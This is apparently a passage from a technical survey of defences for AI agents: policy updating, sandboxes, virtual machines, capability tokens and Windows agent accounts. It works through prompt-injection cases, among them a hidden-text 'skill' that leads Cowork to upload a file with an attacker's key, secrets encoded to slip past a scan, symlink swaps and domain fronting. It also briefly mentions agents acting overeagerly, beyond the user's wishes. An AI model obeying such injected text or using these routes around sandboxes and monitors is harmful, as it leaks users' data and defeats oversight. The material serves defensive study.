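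The developers also tried three attacks on the updating step. One added a sentence to each injection asking for a policy update that would permit the necessary tools. This raised overall attack success only from 2.2 to 4.0 per cent, but in banking, successes rose from 4 to 18 out of 144. The developers call the mechanism robust, but their evidence is weak because they wrote these sentences in advance and did not revise them after each failure. The later test by Narisetty and colleagues also used only one template.

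Updating the rules is also slow. An average task took 4.5 seconds without Progent and 13.25 seconds with it. Of the added time, updating the rules took 7.2 seconds, writing the first set took 1.55 seconds, and checking the calls took 0.002 seconds.

### Approval for every added right

Christodorescu and colleagues propose that researchers write policies in languages a program can analyze, so that the host can determine how a new policy changes the agent's rights. A revised version of *Progent* does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Progent automatically applies a proposed update that only removes rights, but somebody has to approve an update that adds any.

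An update is a narrowing if the current rules already allow every tool call that the proposed rules allow. When the user moves from commenting on issue 745 to summarising it, the agent loses permission to write and gains no new permissions, so the change needs no approval. If issue 745 depends on another issue, permission to read that one would be an addition. Progent would require approval whether a colleague had mentioned the other issue or an attacker had planted the link.

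Attackers can therefore no longer add rights unnoticed, even if they completely mislead the model that proposes the update. This improves on the first version and does not depend on which model writes the rules. Narisetty and colleagues cite a fall in attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, presumably measured on the revised version.

But the solver compares the new rules with the old ones, not with what the user wants. Suppose the first policy lets the assistant write to anyone because the request contained only Ruth's name. In his email, the stranger gives his own address as Ruth's new one, and the model restricts the recipient to that address. This narrows the policy, so Progent would apply the change without asking. To prevent this, the host must set a narrow policy from the start, for example by looking up Ruth's address in the user's address book before the assistant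 reads any mail.

Approvals also return some of the work to the user. She may understand a request to read one more issue, but many people approve such prompts without reading them. Progent's first version acknowledged that the system could not combine coverage of every task, full automation and formal guarantees. Having a model write the rules automates the work but gives up the guarantees that hand-written rules keep.

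### IsolateGPT: a compartment for each application

Another way to avoid writing a rule for every call is to divide the agent. *IsolateGPT* (2024) deals with assistants that load applications from several makers. In an ordinary assistant, all the applications' descriptions share one memory, and the model can call any application and pass information freely between them. A malicious travel application could therefore influence how the assistant uses an unrelated mail application.

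IsolateGPT runs each application in a separate environment. According to *Progent*, the user has to intervene before a potentially dangerous action, such as an exchange between applications or an irreversible step. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find her flight number in her mail and check her in with the airline. The mail application finds the number, and she approves passing it to the airline's application. If an attacker has planted text in her mail to get a message from her bank sent along with the flight number, she has a chance to notice.

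IsolateGPT's developers report that it protects against many attacks without any loss of functionality, but a task that combines several applications can interrupt the user several times. Progent's developers suggest adding rules like theirs to handle routine exchanges. This would reduce the interruptions but raise again the question of who writes the rules.

IsolateGPT's compartments also follow the boundaries between applications, but the mail assistant's problem lies within a single application. The stranger's paragraph and the bank's message are both in the mailbox, and the same application can read and send mail. IsolateGPT could ask the user before an irreversible step such as sending a message, but if the user allowed mail to go out without asking, isolating the application from others would not stop the theft.

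### Rights that outlast the step that needed them

Even a correct rule can stay in force for too long. The assistant needs permission to write to Ruth only until it has sent the message, but it may keep that permission while it reads the rest of the mail. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for a temporary permission that outlasts its purpose. The paper also presents Portico, a system that withdraws such permissions from coding agents.

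Portico starts from a written contract for the task. The contract lists the rights the agent has at the beginning, the rights it can request later, the events that end those rights, and the actions that are always forbidden. In the paper's main example, a programmer wants an agent to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and carry it over into `serialization.py`.

1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the test.
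2. It tries to read some notes about packaging. Portico refuses because the contract does not include them.
3. It requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows this at the current stage, so Portico issues one token for reading the file and another for writing to it.
4. The agent reads and edits the file with these tokens.
5. The tests pass. Portico cancels both tokens and removes them from the list of actions that the agent can choose.
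6. The agent tries to use an old token again, and Portico refuses.

These tokens are close to the capabilities Hardy described. The agent cannot reopen a finished step by giving a new reason. Reopening one requires an event the host trusts, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks and made the same decisions until the tokens expired. After that, Portico rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an expired right, while the other version allowed them all. In a separate test of writing with expired rights, Portico blocked all six forbidden changes, and the other version allowed them.

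These results follow almost directly from the design, because a system that never withdraws a right will keep allowing its use. They confirm that Portico works as specified, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old rights in ordinary work. In a test more relevant to everyday use, the agent could see every possible action while Portico enforced the same rules. No forbidden action succeeded, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84 over four tasks. Hiding rights the agent doesn't currently need therefore seems to keep it from wasting steps on them.

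Someone still has to write Portico's rules, which means foreseeing that the task might require `serialization.py` and deciding that passing tests mark the end of that step. Santos-Grueiro does not study how best to produce such contracts. Also, if the agent reads a password in a file, the password stays in its prompt even after Portico withdraws access by cancelling the token. A tool that can send data elsewhere could then leak the password, unless the host also limits where that tool may connect.

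## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: sandboxes and virtual machines

Progent and Portico control which tool calls can run. A sandbox limits what a program can reach once it is running, including where it can send a password it has read. Anthropic builds a sandbox into Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and uses a virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. In May 2026, Anthropic published an account of both designs and the attacks that got past them. Its figures come from the company's own data.

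### Why Anthropic stopped asking about every command

Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer and does much of its work through a shell, a text interface for typing commands. At launch, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Most users could read shell commands, so Anthropic expected them to notice a dangerous one.

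Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests. Attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, but Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. It noticed this "approval fatigue" within weeks. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting only works if the user notices a problem, which gets harder as commands grow longer and several agents work at once.

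Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, where commands can run without approval because the operating system limits the damage they can do. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use. The figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented, although users may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them.

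Auto mode came later and also reduces prompts, but it misses about 17 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic describes it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

### What Seatbelt and bubblewrap enforce

On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool. Both rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or a network connection. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly every file on the computer but can write only in the folder where the user is working. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the domain name of each connection and has Claude Code ask the user about each new domain.

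These limits also apply to every program the command starts, which a check on the command's text cannot ensure. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes attacks by its red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They asked agents to install a software package, a routine request for a coding agent, but the package contained malicious code that ran during installation. A rule that allowed the install command would have let this code run, whereas a sandbox would still have confined it.

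The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. Without the network limit, a misled agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Without the file limit, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that the sandbox kept even a successful injection "fully isolated". The company's later documentation, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, is more modest and lists several gaps:

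- The user has to switch the sandbox on.
- It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can ask to run it outside, where its safety again depends on the user's approval.
- If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

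The last of these is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, although an administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole agent inside a boundary such as a container or virtual machine. This also confines hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points, and tools connected through MCP.

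Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that attackers could exploit before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, if a programmer downloaded a stranger's project to review and its settings file defined a hook, Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether she trusted the folder. The model played no part in this. Anthropic fixed the flaw by having Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading a project's settings.

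### A request with nothing suspicious in it

In the internal exercise described earlier, Claude Code almost always sent out an employee's cloud credentials after he pasted in a colleague's prompt. Anthropic's training and classifiers are designed to catch text that departs from what the user wants. Here the user himself gave the instruction, so there was no conflict to detect. Reading credentials and contacting a server are also normal steps in setting up software on a cloud service. Recognising the theft would have required knowing who controlled the server.

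The sandbox's default settings provide only some of the network and file limits that Anthropic considers necessary here. They let commands read the file where Amazon's cloud tools store credentials. The proxy would have prompted the employee for approval before connecting to the unfamiliar domain, but he already believed he was helping a colleague and might well have agreed. Administrators can prevent both problems by forbidding reads of credential folders and blocking unlisted domains without prompting the user.

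The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. Staff posted it in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Relying on the environment alone was also a mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely depended on that single layer when testing its models and needed several layers.

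### A virtual machine for office workers

Cowork's users handle documents rather than code. Anthropic did not think they should have to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every `.tmp` file in a folder and its subfolders. Cowork therefore needed a boundary that did not depend on the user's judgement.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system on the real one. Software called a hypervisor, here supplied by Apple or Microsoft, keeps the two apart. Cowork's virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. It can access only two parts of the user's computer, the folder she selects and a folder of Claude's settings. Her credentials stay in the real computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token with fewer rights that is valid for one session. A misled agent can still damage the selected folder,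 but Cowork can limit the damage by opening the folder as read-only or preventing deletions.

The separate kernel also protects against attacks that exploit a flaw in the real computer's kernel. Claude Code's sandbox does not fully address these attacks because Seatbelt and bubblewrap share that kernel, and Anthropic warns developers that such a flaw could let a program escape.

At first, Cowork's entire agent ran inside the virtual machine. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether each command runs inside it, and planted text or a tired user could get that process to make an exception. Cowork had no such process. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the part that runs the model and chooses tool calls onto the real computer, leaving only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP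 tools out, partly because some had to work with programs on the real computer.

Anthropic says that moving the agent had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. But the virtual machine does not confine the agent's other tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that web search and web fetching bypass Cowork's network limits. Even if the virtual machine works perfectly, a tool that opens web pages can leak data through the addresses it requests, as in the mail assistant example.

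### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved domains, including that of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Anthropic's services. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, describes how an attacker could use this domain to steal a file.

1. The user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
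2. She uploaded a document that she had found online. It posed as a "skill", a file that teaches Claude how to do a task, and contained the attacker's instructions in tiny white text.
3. She asked Cowork to analyse her files with the skill.
4. Following the hidden instructions, the model ran a command to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file storage, using an access key that belonged to the attacker.
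5. The proxy checked the destination, found Anthropic's address on its list and let the file through.
6. The file, a loan estimate with parts of social security numbers, appeared in the attacker's Anthropic account, where he could question Claude about it.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way. The model failed by following the instructions, and the sandbox correctly enforced a rule that was too broad.

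Approving a domain gives programs in the virtual machine access to every function behind it. Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but one entry also let programs upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant". The old entry was closer to ambient authority, because any program in the virtual machine could use all of the domain's functions, even with a stranger's key.

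The fix narrows the grant by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that examines traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, which closes a route like those through Teams and Bing in the Copilot attacks. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as those from any other customer's program.

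Only Anthropic could make this repair. PromptArmor reports that Rehberger had found the same weakness in Claude's chat application before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. When Anthropic released Cowork, it advised users to keep sensitive files away from the tool and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to ask this of non-programmers. In this attack, the user could hardly have seen the injected instructions, and nothing prompted her to stop the upload.

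The repair covers only one address, and Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that approving a broad domain such as GitHub can also let data leak. The standard proxy relies on the domain name that a program gives it and does not look inside encrypted connections. A program may therefore be able to name an approved domain but have the request delivered to a different one, a technique called domain fronting. Companies can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect this traffic.

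Anthropic explains that the version of Claude Code that runs in its cloud gives the agent narrower access to GitHub. The sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox attaches the user's real GitHub token only after checking that the agent is uploading code to the right repository and branch. The agent can therefore upload code for its task without ever holding a token that would work for anything else.

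In these incidents, the components that Anthropic had written itself failed. The hypervisor and the other standard isolation tools, which have withstood years of attacks, did not fail. The proxy with the domain list was new, and Anthropic advises developers to be especially wary of such custom parts.

### What a company's security staff cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and alert security staff to suspicious behaviour. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confines Claude also blocks EDR software from monitoring activity inside it, so the software detects only a single process.

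Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Logs are also weak evidence of an attack that used permitted functions. If malicious instructions in a tool result lead the agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this takes time and misses some attacks. Customers have to decide whether stronger isolation is worth the loss of visibility, and some may have compliance rules that require them to monitor every computer.

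### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's red team published in January 2026, lists three mandatory and six recommended controls for coding agents. The table compares these controls with the default settings of Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Claude Code's sandbox by default |
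|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to approved places | Mandatory | Yes, and the user can approve more |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Yes |
| Block writes to configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | Partly; it protects Claude Code's own settings files |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | No |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | No, only shell commands |
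| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | No |
| Ask again each time an action needs an exception | Recommended | No, an approved domain stays approved |
| Give the agent only the secrets its task needs | Recommended | No, commands inherit credentials from the user's environment |
| Regularly delete or rebuild the sandbox | Recommended | No, it works in the user's own project folder |

Users and administrators can tighten several of these defaults, for example by blocking reads or removing credentials. Cowork meets more of NVIDIA's recommendations because its virtual machine has a separate kernel and doesn't hold the user's credentials. But NVIDIA also advises running local MCP tools inside the sandbox, and Anthropic moved Cowork's outside the virtual machine, leaving administrators to decide which ones to allow.

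NVIDIA says that agents should never be able to change configuration files, even with the user's approval, because other programs may later run commands from those files outside the sandbox. It says users should edit them by hand. It also opposes remembered approvals, since an attacker can reuse a permission that the user once gave for a good reason. Following this advice would mean more prompts, which could bring back approval fatigue. To limit the prompts, NVIDIA recommends letting the agent work freely inside its workspace and blocking the most dangerous actions without asking.

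None of the three mandatory controls would have stopped the theft from Cowork. Anthropic's address would appear on any list of approved destinations, the model only had to read a file in the workspace, and the attacker supplied his own key. NVIDIA recommends "tightly scoped" lists but does not discuss how one address can serve different functions.

In its later tests, NVIDIA found that good network limits made attacks slower and less reliable, because the testers had to do everything through the agent. The testers still got agents to reveal secrets in the chat by leading them there over several messages. Many of these agents answered anyone on the company's internal network, so an attacker on that network could ask them for secrets. NVIDIA therefore makes controlling who can use an agent its first priority, and advises companies to keep long-lived secrets out of the agent's reach.

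### A file's name and the file itself

Sandboxes and permission prompts usually refer to files by name, but a name can lead somewhere unexpected. A symbolic link, for instance, is a folder entry that points to another file. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites a flaw in which six coding assistants wrote through such a link to a file in the user's home folder. Their approval prompts showed only the link's name, so even a careful user would have approved the wrong change. Anthropic warns of a similar mistake with Cowork's folders, which the host must avoid by finding out where a link leads before checking whether the path is permitted.

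Commey traces many recent attacks on coding agents to this gap between the name the host checks and the object the program then uses. The gap also affects commands. For example, an allowlist may permit `git show`, which displays earlier versions of code, but an option can make it overwrite a settings file. Commey's prototype for macOS, ZTAC, keeps the agent in a sandbox where it cannot open even its own project files. The agent has to send each request to a broker, a program outside the sandbox. The broker works out which object the request refers to, applies the rules to that object, and checks that it is still using the same object when it acts.

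Suppose `config.txt` is a link to `.env`, a file that holds passwords. If the agent asks to read `config.txt`, the broker shows the reviewer a request to read `.env`. In an early version of ZTAC, a reviewer could approve reading a harmless certificate through a link, and the agent could then redirect the link to `.env` and reuse the approval. Commey now ties each approval to the object itself and lets the agent use that approval only once.

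Commey tested five configurations against 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker completely controlled the agent. The table also shows how much ordinary work each configuration allowed.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Single operations completed | Longer workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
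| The same list with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC's broker, without the sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

Commey modelled the third configuration on the sandboxes in commercial agents, including Claude Code's, but only approximately. The 56 successes therefore do not measure Claude Code, which protects its own settings files and can ask the user before it edits others. The result does show that a sandbox for commands can miss attacks that finish outside it. In eight attacks, the agent left a file in the workspace that a program outside the sandbox would later run or follow, such as a task for the programmer's editor, and all eight got past the simple sandbox. ZTAC blocked three and held five for review, because its rules cover the files that such programs are known to use. Someone has to keep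 those rules up to date, and they cannot cover everything. For example, the agent may change a test that the programmer will run herself the next time she builds the program.

ZTAC's extra security makes it considerably less useful. It blocks programs from starting other programs, which many build tools need to do, and this was one reason three of the seven workflows failed. It also required approval eight times in 46 operations. A simulated reviewer approved every request, so the test does not show how well tired people would decide. Speed is less of a problem, since a request takes about 4 milliseconds to pass through the broker. All the tests used one small Python project. Building the attacks exposed eight flaws in ZTAC itself, so there may be others.

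The two attacks that succeeded against the full system sent a secret key to an approved address. A scan for secrets missed the key because the agent had encoded it in one attack and split it between two requests in the other. ZTAC's network rules specify a computer and a port but not the functions available there, so they would also have allowed Cowork's upload, unless the scan had recognised the attacker's key. To prevent such leaks, Commey suggests tracking where sensitive data goes, as CaMeL and FIDES do, or never giving one agent both a secret and a way to send it out.

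## OpenClaw and Windows: the user's account or one for the agent

Anthropic and Commey built their own boundaries around agents because desktop operating systems offer little protection by default. An operating system keeps different users' files apart, but the programs a user runs have most of that user's rights. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread quickly in early 2026, runs with those rights unless its owner restricts it. For Windows, Microsoft chose in late 2025 to give the agent its own account instead.

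### What a desktop account protects

Desktop accounts go back to shared computers like Tymshare's, where users needed protection from one another. The system treats a program as acting for the person who started it. If two people share a PC, neither can normally open the other's documents, but a game that one of them installs can usually open that person's tax return. Agents normally get the same access. *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, from ilsoftware.it, explains that a program normally inherits the permissions of the Windows account that starts it. If an agent launches PowerShell or Python, the new process can use those permissions too.

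Phone makers put the boundary between apps instead. Android gives each app its own user ID in the underlying Linux system, a mechanism originally used to separate people. Each app has private storage that other apps cannot open, and it needs the user's permission to read her contacts or use her camera. iPhones confine apps in a similar way. A misled assistant on a phone therefore can't simply open the banking app's files. On Android, however, the user can weaken this protection by approving an app as an accessibility service, which lets it read the screen and press buttons in other apps.

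Desktop systems have adopted some of these limits. For example, macOS asks users before an app opens their Documents folder. But people want an assistant like OpenClaw because it works across many programs, so they have a reason to approve whatever access it requests.

### OpenClaw with its owner's authority

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a gateway, a program on the owner's computer that connects chat apps to a language model. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack among OpenClaw's channels. The owner can send a request from her phone, and the agent does the work on her computer. She can also connect OpenClaw to sensitive accounts and to browser sessions where she is already signed in, and add "skills" written by others.

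OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), written in January when the project was still called Clawdbot, says the assistant can run any shell command, read and write files, use network services and send messages. The developers tell owners that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advise them to decide who can talk to the assistant, where it can act and what it can touch.

Controlling who can talk to the agent doesn't stop indirect prompt injection. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes one such attack, in which commands are hidden in a document. In a scenario from Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, the owner asks the agent to research a topic and post about it on social media. A search result contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads her secrets and publishes them through the same posting function she asked it to use.

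In one of the earliest warnings, the security company Snyk wrote that giving the assistant a shell on the owner's machine was "one prompt injection away from disaster" (quoted in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*).

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested this with 205 attack cases, first with GPT-5.4 mini as the model and then with Kimi K2.5. With both models, OpenClaw was weak where outside text enters and where the agent updates its stored state. It often carried out requests to explore the computer, perhaps because it normally lists files and settings as part of its work. With GPT-5.4 mini, it was better at stopping attempts to run malicious code, and none of the 14 attempts to prepare resources for later use succeeded. With Kimi K2.5, 6 of 28 attempts to evade its defences worked, including injections disguised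 in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A more resistant model would probably stop more attacks, but the owner's protection would still depend on which model she chose.

### Bugs in OpenClaw and what its developers changed

The developers also had ordinary bugs to fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) cites several advisories from February 2026. One concerns an escape from a Docker container, an isolated environment that OpenClaw can use as a sandbox. An attacker could interfere with the settings for the container's network and for the folders it shares with the computer. In another, text from one session could plant instructions in a different session. Outside the program itself, a malicious skill named "yahoofinance" on ClawHub, the project's online catalogue, installed malware in two stages.

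A later bug could keep an old permission in force. OpenClaw computed a short code from the sandbox's settings to decide whether to build a new container. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, some changes in the order of the settings left the code unchanged, so an owner who reordered the shared folders or name servers could unknowingly keep using the old container. A better model would not fix this, because the model had no part in deciding whether to build a new container.

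Some of the owner's protection depends on her own settings. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, according to GitLab's database, but the owner can expose it to a network. By late February, OpenClaw's documentation opened with a command, `openclaw security audit`, that looks for an exposed gateway, exposed browser controls and overly broad permissions, and has a `--fix` option meant to repair them. The audit can help an owner correct mistakes, but it doesn't protect her from a hostile message if she has deliberately given the assistant access to her mailbox and a shell.

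The problems continued into the autumn. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 358 GitHub issues tagged as security-related and kept the 180 that described concrete concerns. In these, the researchers identified 521 weaknesses of 59 types, mostly in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They conclude that the weaknesses reflect recurring failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. The count comes from reports by users and developers, so it shows which weaknesses people found, not how often criminals exploited them.

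### A separate Windows account for the agent

In October 2025, Microsoft announced an experimental feature called the agent workspace. Copilot Actions, the first agent to use it, works on the user's files and operates programs by clicking and typing. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions runs under an agent account instead of the user's. It works in its own Windows session, with a separate desktop, while the user continues to work in theirs. Microsoft also promised to defend the workspace's boundary under its usual criteria for security repairs.

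Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the rights that come with this account:

- The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can switch it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the PC.
- The agent can get read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.
- It has only limited access to the rest of her profile, but can open folders that every signed-in user can open.
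- It can use any program installed for all users, unless someone installs the program only for particular accounts.

At first, the main way to withdraw access to the six folders was to turn off the whole feature. In preview builds documented in December 2025, Microsoft added a settings page for each agent. Windows now asks before sharing the folders, and the user can always allow access, decide each time or refuse. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who wants help with her downloads must also share her documents. Permission to read and change all six folders at any time meets none of the three conditions in Microsoft's own principles, which say that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

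A separate account makes it easier to trace what happened. When OpenClaw deletes a file under the user's account, the system's ordinary records may not distinguish this from the user's own action. If the agent has its own account, Windows can record the deletion under that account's name. This doesn't prevent the damage, but an administrator can find out which account caused it and disable that account without locking out the user.

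Microsoft warns that even with the new account, malicious content in a document or on the screen "can override agent instructions" and lead to data theft or malware installation. It advises users to understand these risks before they turn the feature on.

### Execution containers and OpenClaw on Windows

Microsoft has since generalised the design. In June 2026 it previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let a developer list the files and network destinations that an agent's code may use. The operating system, not the agent, enforces the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the announcement of the general release on 7 October, gives the reason: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." In its example, a coding agent may edit a website's files and read the production server's configuration but may not change it, even if the model selects that as the fastest way to finish.

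Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several levels of isolation that share one set of rules. A process container restricts a program within the user's own environment. A session container has its own Windows account and keeps the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, much as the agent workspace does. There are also Linux containers, and Microsoft is working on small, still experimental virtual machines for riskier tasks.

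Windows doesn't always give the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a pattern for coding in which the agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code can run inside containers. As with Claude Code's sandbox, anything that runs outside the containers keeps the user's rights.

OpenClaw became a test of these containers. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* reports that OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft about working together. Microsoft helped build a Windows app for it, and by June, OpenClaw could run its gateway and the component that acts on the PC through MXC. Owners can now run OpenClaw on Windows without giving it all their rights, but it will do less.

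Microsoft warned developers using the early preview not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet, and said that some of the rules its tools generated were too permissive. On Windows, the preview could not filter connections by host or exclude particular files from a permitted folder. In its October announcement, Microsoft presents MXC as a finished product and lists network destinations among the things a policy can limit. That is Microsoft's description of its own product, and only attacks by people who know the design will show how secure the containers are.

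Developers also have to find out which permissions an agent needs. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes. The normal mode blocks whatever the policy does not allow. The learning mode also blocks it but records each refusal, and the permissive mode records the action and lets it through. These records can help a developer write a narrower policy. But if she runs the agent on real mail and then permits everything it tried to do, she may allow an action that was prompted by text planted in the mail.

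Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and NVIDIA's OpenShell already support MXC, and that Microsoft expects Anthropic to follow. At the release, companies were still waiting for the controls that separate an agent's identity from an employee's across Microsoft's services, and for a way to manage the policies centrally through Intune, Microsoft's tool for administering PCs.

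### The stranger's message on both systems

Suppose the user asks OpenClaw to summarise today's mail. It runs under her account with a shell and is signed in to her mailbox. It follows the instructions in the stranger's white text, sends him the bank's message and leaves his email out of the summary. Removing the function for sending mail would not protect her, because the model could write a shell command that uploads the message to his server. He could also tell OpenClaw to send him files unrelated to mail, or to change a startup file so that his commands run again tomorrow.

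Now suppose an agent in a Windows workspace gets the same request. Its account normally can't open the private data that her mail program keeps elsewhere in her profile, so it can't summarise her mail until she signs in to her mailbox from inside the workspace. The agent can then read and send all her mail, and the stranger's paragraph leads to the same theft. Windows still protects the files she did not share, but the task required her to share the mailbox.

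The table also includes an MXC container whose policy allows access to one empty working folder and connections only to the mail service. In every case, the model follows all of the stranger's instructions and the assistant has permission to send mail.

| What the stranger wants | OpenClaw in the owner's account | Windows agent workspace | MXC with a narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's message, sent to him by mail | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
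| A tax return from the Documents folder | Succeeds | Succeeds if she has shared the folders | Fails |
| Login keys stored elsewhere in her profile | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A direct upload to his own server | Succeeds | Probably succeeds, through a browser | Fails |
| A planted email to her contacts in her name | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A summary that leaves out his message | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

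These results follow from the documented rights, not from a test of the products. The failures also assume that the boundaries hold and that nobody has granted an exception. They show a benefit, since a thief who gets one email does less harm than one who gets every key on the computer. But no setting in the table lets the agent read the bank's message while preventing it from sending that message to a stranger.

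Moving the agent to another machine, as Google does for the Gemini app, doesn't change this either. Microsoft rents out cloud PCs for agents, and an OpenClaw user can run hers on a spare computer, but the agent still needs access to her mailbox.

Giving an agent its own account can even create a confused deputy. Suppose a company gives one agent an account with access to the personnel files and lets every employee ask it questions. An employee who can't open those files may now get the agent to read them for him. Hardy's compiler had the same problem. Microsoft acknowledges that what a shared agent can do depends on several questions, including who is asking and what authority that person has. Its principles therefore forbid an agent to have more rights than the user who started it. To apply this rule to a shared agent, the host must recalculate the agent's rights for each request.

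### "Reply only to this person"

The host in the earlier example gave the mail assistant a capability to send one reply to Ruth. Windows cannot build that capability from rights over files, processes and network addresses, because a reply to Ruth and a message to the stranger both leave as encrypted data from the same process to the same mail server. Blocking either the process or the server stops both messages.

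Only the mail program has the information to tell them apart, so its developer has to provide a narrower function. The mail program could keep the login and offer the operating system a function named "reply once to this message". Windows would let the agent's account call that function and nothing else in the mail program. The mail program would fill in Ruth's address from the message the user had selected and refuse a second call. This is Hardy's remedy again, with the operating system granting the capability and the application defining what it permits.

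On Windows, developers can list agent connectors, which are MCP servers, in a register on the PC, and the user decides which connectors each agent may use. Microsoft built the first ones for File Explorer and Windows settings. The settings connector lets an agent switch the screen to dark mode without having to operate the whole Settings program. Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions similarly let app developers declare actions that an assistant can call.

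A connector is only as narrow as its developer makes it. If a mail connector has one function that sends any text to any address, permission to use that connector includes everything the stranger needs. Developers have little reason to write a function for answering one person when a general one serves more purposes. Meng and colleagues' ceLLMate has the same difficulty, because it needs websites to describe their requests.

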